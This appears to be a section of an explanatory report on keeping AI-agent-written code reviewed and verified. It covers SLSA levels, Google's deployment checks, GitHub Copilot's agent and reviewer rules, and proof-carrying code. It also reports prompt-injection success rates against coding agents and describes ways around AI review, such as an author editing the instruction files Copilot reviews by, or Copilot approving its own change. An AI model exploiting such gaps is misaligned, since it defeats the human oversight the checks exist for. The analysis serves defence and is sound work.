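Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to compare auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review. None of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, whereas 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this gap comes from the models, not the reviewers, because the attacks almost never succeeded against Claude even without auto mode (0.09%). The more useful comparison is within Codex, where the success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI's protections therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, far below the 99.3% in OpenAI's own test. However, the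 two tests used different attacks, and OpenAI had already released a newer version of Auto-review when Anthropic published the result.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its study gives little reason to trust approvals from someone who has already clicked through fifty prompts, but a developer who sees one request a day and knows it affects a live system has much more reason to read it.

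## SLSA and Google's deployment checks: requiring evidence before code runs

A careful approval does little good if the live system will also run code that nobody approved. An attacker might deploy a different version of a program from the approved one, or a hurried colleague might skip the review. A system can guard against both by refusing to run any artifact without evidence a machine can check.

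This evidence is usually an *attestation*, a signed statement about an artifact. It identifies the artifact by its *hash*, a short string computed from the file's contents. Any change to the file changes the hash, so the statement won't match an altered copy. The signature shows which system made the statement. Attestations are the usual way to supply *provenance*, a verifiable record of who wrote an artifact, who approved it and how it was built.

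SLSA, the main open standard in this area, advises against relying on upload permissions instead of such records. If only the build system could upload releases, every release would have to come from it, but projects rarely get their permissions exactly right, and people tend to end up with access they shouldn't have.

### SLSA's levels

SLSA (pronounced "salsa") stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), has two tracks. The source track covers how people write, review and store code, and the build track covers how a build system turns the code into a package. The table draws on SLSA's *Source* and *Build*.

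| Level | Main requirement | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | The project uses version control | Which exact state of the code a user has |
| Source 2 | The hosting platform keeps a permanent history and signs a record of each change | Who changed the code, and when |
| Source 3 | The platform enforces the project's own rules without interruption | That each change followed those rules |
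| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change | That nobody changed the code alone |
| Build 1 | The package comes with provenance | How the package was built, if nobody has lied |
| Build 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the provenance | That nobody altered the package after the build |
| Build 3 | The platform isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from them | That tampering during the build would have needed a serious flaw in the platform |

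Continuity matters at Source 3 because an administrator could switch off a rule, push a change and switch the rule back on. SLSA therefore requires the platform to track when each rule was in force. If a rule lapses, the project can claim it again only from a new starting point, so the record would show that the administrator's change was not covered. The attacker at Trivy moved dozens of existing version tags, which SLSA prohibits from Source 2 upwards.

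Two attacks show how the build levels differ. At Codecov, a company that measures test coverage, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file for users to download. According to SLSA, provenance would have shown that the file did not come from the expected build. At the software company SolarWinds, attackers took over the build platform and altered the program during each build. A compromised platform can sign false provenance, so the defence against this kind of attack is a platform that is hard to take over.

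A package's SLSA level doesn't reflect the levels of the outside packages it uses. If an AI agent adds a poorly run package to a project at Build 3, the project stays at Build 3. SLSA works this way because a project that had to wait for all its dependencies to comply might never start.

### An agent's fix, from commit to release

Suppose the maintainers of the invented calendar library aim for Source 4 and Build 3. One maintainer, Ana, asks GitHub's Copilot cloud agent to fix a leap-day bug.

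1. The agent commits a fix to its own branch. According to GitHub's *Application card*, the commit names Copilot as author and Ana as co-author, carries a signature, and links to the log of the agent's session. The signature shows that the commit came from Copilot and that nobody has altered it since.
2. Ana and another maintainer, Ben, read the change and approve it. If the agent then edits it again, they have to approve the new version.
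3. One of them merges the change. A hosting platform that supports the source track signs a statement that the new state of the code meets Source 4.
4. A hosted build platform fetches that state of the code directly from the project and builds the package. It signs provenance that gives the source, the build steps, any options and the package's hash.
5. A download site, or a program on a user's computer, decides whether to accept the package.

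In the last step, the verifier accepts package *a* only if all of these hold:

- the provenance carries a valid signature from a build platform the verifier trusts;
- *h*(*a*), the hash of the package, equals the hash in the provenance;
- the source, build steps and options match those the verifier expects for the calendar library;
- a signed statement puts that state of the source at Source 4.

The verifier would reject a package that Ana built on her laptop, even from the same code. It would also have rejected the XZ Utils releases, because a maintainer prepared them by hand and they differed from the public source.

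The build levels support the premise that the code people reviewed is the code that runs, but only if somebody decides what provenance to expect and rejects packages that don't match. SLSA lets each community decide when to check and how to handle failures. Even excellent provenance doesn't make a package safer for a user whose installer doesn't check it.

Checks at release also come too late if a test job or Ana's laptop has already run the agent's fix. Build 3 limits one consequence by forbidding one build from influencing another, as Cline's issue-sorting job could through a shared cache.

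### Can an agent be one of the two people?

SLSA's Source Level 4 addresses the premise about independence by requiring two trusted people for every change. Either one submits it and the other reviews it, or both review it. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the project has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an agent can write the change but can't count as one of the two trusted people. Because the submitter in Ana's case is arguably the agent, it is safer to assume that she and Ben must both review the fix.

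Under SLSA, a project may give a "trusted robot", such as the update tool Dependabot, a permanent exception that lets it merge changes without two-person review. The robot must be one whose identity and code no single person can influence. Granting a coding agent this exception would defeat the purpose of the rule, even though the agent might literally meet the definition because its vendor controls its code. An update tool follows a fixed procedure, but a coding agent does what its user asks and sometimes follows instructions in a stranger's bug report, so one person can influence nearly everything it writes.

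SLSA's own threat analysis is stricter. It recommends review by two people even for changes that robots write, and warns that anyone who can both approve changes and control a robot account could write a change as the robot and approve it as themselves. A maintainer who prompts an agent and then approves its work is in the same position, usually with no bad intent. SLSA suggests barring robots from contributing or reviewing, or requiring more human reviews when they do.

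The two-person rule assumes that reviewers can recognise harm, but doesn't ensure that they will. SLSA states that it does not currently address a reviewer who approves without reading, a harmful change that looks innocent, or two trusted people who collude. It says reviews should cover security, and the experiments on human reviewers suggest that this reminder is useful. But a signed record of Ben's approval shows only that he, or someone using his account, approved the fix, not that he understood it.

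### Google's Binary Authorization for Borg

SLSA grew partly out of Binary Authorization for Borg, a system that Google built for its own use. Borg runs Google's programs, including Search, Maps and YouTube, across its data centres, and Binary Authorization checks what Borg may run (Google, 2019). Google wanted to stop an employee, or somebody who had taken over an employee's account, from reaching users' data by deploying a program that nobody else had reviewed.

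In this hypothetical example, an agent writes the same leap-day fix for a Google service that displays people's appointments. Google's public description of its deployment checks, last updated in May 2024, doesn't mention AI agents, so the example treats the agent as an ordinary author under the written rules.

An engineer other than the author approves the fix, and it enters Google's central code repository. The build system runs in a locked-down environment, isolated from the employees who request builds. It turns the code into a program and signs a certificate that lists the sources, the outside components, the build options and the program's hash.

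Somebody then asks Borg to run the new version under the service's *identity*, the account that the service uses to read appointments. Before starting it, Borg checks the program against a policy written for that service. By default, the policy requires that:

- Google can trace the program to source code that people can read, and keeps that source for at least 18 months;
- the source came from the proper place in the repository;
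- the settings supplied at launch went through the same review as code.

If the program passes the check, Borg starts it and gives it cryptographic credentials, which it uses to prove its identity when it requests data from other services. Borg runs the check even if the person or program requesting the launch has permission to deploy. An agent could therefore request the launch without being the code's author or approver, and its request would add nothing to the evidence.

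In this arrangement, the right to read appointments belongs to a reviewed program, not to whoever starts it. Google's check provides a procedure for raising an artifact's integrity level, which Biba's strict policy lacked, and leaves a record of it. The rule on settings removes the difference that Spradlin and colleagues described between how engineers treat code and settings. The policies are also code, so an engineer can't loosen one without another engineer's approval.

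Google's system ensures about as well as any public example that all code is reviewed and that the reviewed version is the one that runs, but it still has gaps. The launch check establishes that code is in the repository, which, in Google's words, "generally implies" that somebody reviewed it. SLSA warns against this kind of inference from a repository's rules, though it is fairly safe here because Google has a single repository with one set of rules. Google doesn't apply the same review to every change that outsiders make to the open-source code it imports. Services without sensitive data can have looser policies. Some experimental machine learning work doesn't suit review before deployment, so Google uses other controls for it.

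Independent review depends on approval from one engineer other than the author. If the agent counts as the author, the engineer who asked for the fix could approve it, and no second person would need to review it. Google would have to treat the requester as an author to keep the rule's original effect.

### What GitHub lets its own agent do

The rule in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* against counting the requester's approval covers exactly this case. The table gives the main rules for the cloud agent as GitHub's documentation and announcements described them between March and September 2026.

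| Question | Default rule | What an administrator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Who can give the agent work? | People who can write to the project | Who has that access |
| Where may it push? | The branch of an existing pull request, or a new branch of its own | Further restrictions on branches |
| Which build secrets can it read? | None, except those placed in a special Copilot environment | Which secrets to put there |
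| When do its changes start build jobs? | After someone with write access approves the run | Since March 2026, jobs can start without approval |
| Does the requester's approval count? | No | How many other approvals to require |
| Does an approval by Copilot's reviewer count? | No, it only comments | Since September 2026, it can count, for chosen files |

Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* describes the agent as preparing changes on a branch for people to review. With the default settings, the agent can only write changes, and a person must act before any change reaches the build system or the main branch.

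The 2026 changes all give automation a larger role. In August, GitHub (2026) extended its full AI review to pull requests opened by the cloud agent. Automatic reviews of those pull requests had previously been limited. A few days later, GitHub added an option to let Copilot's reviewer approve pull requests, which is still in public preview. Every Copilot review now includes an opinion on whether the change is ready, but that opinion alone doesn't count as an approval.

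GitHub's announcement of the approval option doesn't exclude the cloud agent's own pull requests. If a project requires one approval and lets Copilot supply it, Copilot might both write a change and give the only required approval. This would not meet Source 4, and the review's independence would depend on how much the two Copilot systems' mistakes overlap.

Copilot reviews code using written instructions stored in the project, which it reads from the branch under review instead of the main branch. This lets developers try out new instructions before merging them, but it also lets the author of a change edit the instructions Copilot will follow when reviewing it. This matters little while Copilot only leaves comments that a person reads, but much more once its approval counts. Administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve, and the instruction files are obvious ones to exclude.

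For the calendar library, the default rules fall just short of SLSA's standard. With one required approval, Ben has to approve the fix, but Ana doesn't have to read it. If the project requires two approvals, it needs a third maintainer, because Ana's still doesn't count. If there are only two maintainers, all they can do is agree that whoever requests a change will also read it, and trust each other to do so.

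### Rebuilding to compare

SLSA and Google's checks both require users to trust a build platform. Reproducible builds reduce the need for that trust. A build is reproducible if repeating it with the same inputs gives a bit-for-bit identical file. Several parties can then build the calendar library from the same source and compare hashes. If one platform has added something to its copy, its hash won't match the others.

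Many builds aren't reproducible at first. A build that writes the current time into the program produces a different file on every run, so the maintainers have to remove such differences before a mismatch can signal a problem. To compare builds, companies that keep their source private must either show it to outsiders or pay for several separate build systems of their own. SLSA accepts reproducible builds as one way to meet its build levels but doesn't require them.

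The comparison's reliability depends on how independent the builders are. As an invented example, if each of two builders has a 1% chance of being under an attacker's control and the chances are independent, an attacker controls both with probability 0.01² = 0.0001, or 0.01%. If half of each builder's risk instead comes from a flaw in software that both use, an attacker who exploits it controls both, and the probability rises to about 0.5%, fifty times as high. Likewise, if every builder uses Thompson's doctored compiler, they will all produce the same backdoor and their hashes will match.

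Matching hashes strengthen the premise that the program corresponds to the source people could read, but they provide no evidence about the other three premises. If the maintainers merged a harmful line, every copy will contain it. SLSA adds that rebuilding doesn't protect against bad dependencies or tampering on the way to the user.

### Code that brings its own proof

All of these records show who approved an artifact and where it was built. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) instead proposed evidence about the code itself. The party that will run the code publishes a safety policy, and the code's writer supplies a mathematical proof that the code satisfies it. A small program then checks the proof. The writer has to find the proof, which can be very hard, but checking it is mechanical.

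For example, the calendar library might go through a list of *n* appointments, numbered from 0. The policy lets a program read position *i* only if 0 ≤ *i* < *n*, since reading outside the list could expose other data in memory. The program starts with *i* = 0 and, as long as *i* < *n*, reads appointment *i* and adds 1 to *i*. The writer also states a fact that should hold on every pass, which here is 0 ≤ *i*.

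From the code and this stated fact, a tool works out what has to be true for the program to be safe:

- at the start, 0 ≤ 0;
- if 0 ≤ *i* and *i* < *n*, then the read is allowed, because 0 ≤ *i* < *n*;
- if 0 ≤ *i* and *i* < *n*, then 0 ≤ *i* + 1, so the stated fact still holds on the next pass.

All three are true and easy to prove. Suppose the agent had made the common mistake of letting the loop continue while *i* ≤ *n*. The second statement would then be that 0 ≤ *i* and *i* ≤ *n* imply *i* < *n*, which is false when *i* = *n*. The checker would reject the program because no valid proof exists.

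The receiving system works out these statements again from the code it received. If somebody alters the code on the way, the old proof will normally fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered code also obeys the policy. The code needs no signature, and its writer can be a trusted maintainer, a stranger or an AI agent. An early use was packet filters, small programs that an operating system runs in its core to select network traffic, where a bad memory access could crash the machine.

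A proof covers all four premises for the property in the policy, provided that the system runs no code without a proof. The checker examines the code that will run, detects every violation, and isn't affected by the writer's blind spots. Users still have to trust the checker and the tool that produces the statements, but these are far smaller than the programs they are used to check.

A proof establishes nothing beyond that property. The calendar library could stay within its list on every read and still put a meeting on the wrong day. A test script could follow every rule about memory and still copy the release key. Ruling that out would require another policy on which files and networks the script may use, and it is probably impossible to write a policy that captures everything a maintainer means by "harmless". Proofs are therefore most useful for narrow, important properties.

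### Cost, delay and approval by habit

Checking records takes little work once the system exists. Google reports that Borg launches more than 4 billion containers, or packaged programs, a week, which is about 6,600 a second and too many for anything but an automated check. Building the system is harder. Google acknowledges that adoption was easier because most of its teams already shared one repository, one review process and one build system, and it advises other companies to introduce such rules gradually. Under SLSA, smaller projects can share platforms. If a hosted build service meets Build 3, every project that uses it can benefit without building its own.

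Review remains expensive because its cost grows with the number of changes. A volunteer who maintains a library alone cannot reach Source 4 at all, however careful they are, and can at best claim the lower source levels or find a second person. It's tempting to buy the second opinion from an AI reviewer. Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* reproduces a GitHub post of 30 November 2026 on three versions of Copilot's reviewer:

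| Version | Average cost per review | Median time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | $0.27 | 3.8 minutes | 69% | 57% |
| Balanced | $1.50 | 3.9 minutes | 75% | 61% |
| Max | $9.27 | 12.4 minutes | 73% | 67% |

Reviewing 1,000 pull requests would cost about $270 with the cheapest version and about $9,270 with the most thorough, whose recall is ten percentage points higher. GitHub estimates recall against problems that other agents or people found, so a flaw that everybody missed doesn't lower the score. At these prices, an AI reviewer is a good addition to a human one, but as the only approver, even the Max version would let through about a third of the known problems.

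Waiting for review causes trouble in emergencies and in very busy projects. When a service is failing, the delay can do more harm than skipping review. Google lets engineers override the launch check if they give a reason. The system records the code they deployed and alerts the service's owners and the central security team. An attacker could misuse the override, but that would trigger the same alerts. A separate check looks at least once a day for running programs that don't meet their policy, including any started with the override.

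In a busy project, changes can arrive faster than anyone can review the result. SLSA gives the example of a team that merges 60 changes an hour, which leaves a reviewer about a minute to check a change against the main branch before the branch changes again. Teams that use agents may easily reach such rates. SLSA describes a workaround in which approved changes collect on a separate branch and enter the main one together. Nobody reviews the combined result before the merge, so the platform has to certify that it contains the approved changes in order and nothing else. This rules out unapproved additions, but not approved changes that are harmful only in combination.

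The hardest objection to answer is that people approve by habit, because an unthinking approval produces the same signed record as a careful one. Each added approver helps less than the last, as SLSA acknowledges, and two reviewers may miss the same flaw. Asking for approval less often seems more promising, since the testers in Anthropic's study became much less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on.

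The package site npm has moved in this direction. Maintainers who released many related packages used to confirm each one with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. According to the same GitHub post collection from Releasebot, they can now approve a whole group at once, and the approval applies only to the exact packages and versions shown. A maintainer releasing thirty packages may pay more attention to one prompt than to thirty, but must also judge all the packages at once. Nobody has published evidence on which arrangement catches more harmful releases.

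SLSA warns projects against reducing reviewers' work by exempting changes that look safe. In its example, a project requires two reviewers for everything except documentation, which it identifies by file extension, and an attacker submits a harmful program with a documentation extension. Coding agents make this exemption riskier because the files that instruct Copilot and similar tools are plain text with the same extension as ordinary documentation. A project that waives review for documentation may therefore also be waiving it for the instructions its agents and AI reviewers follow.
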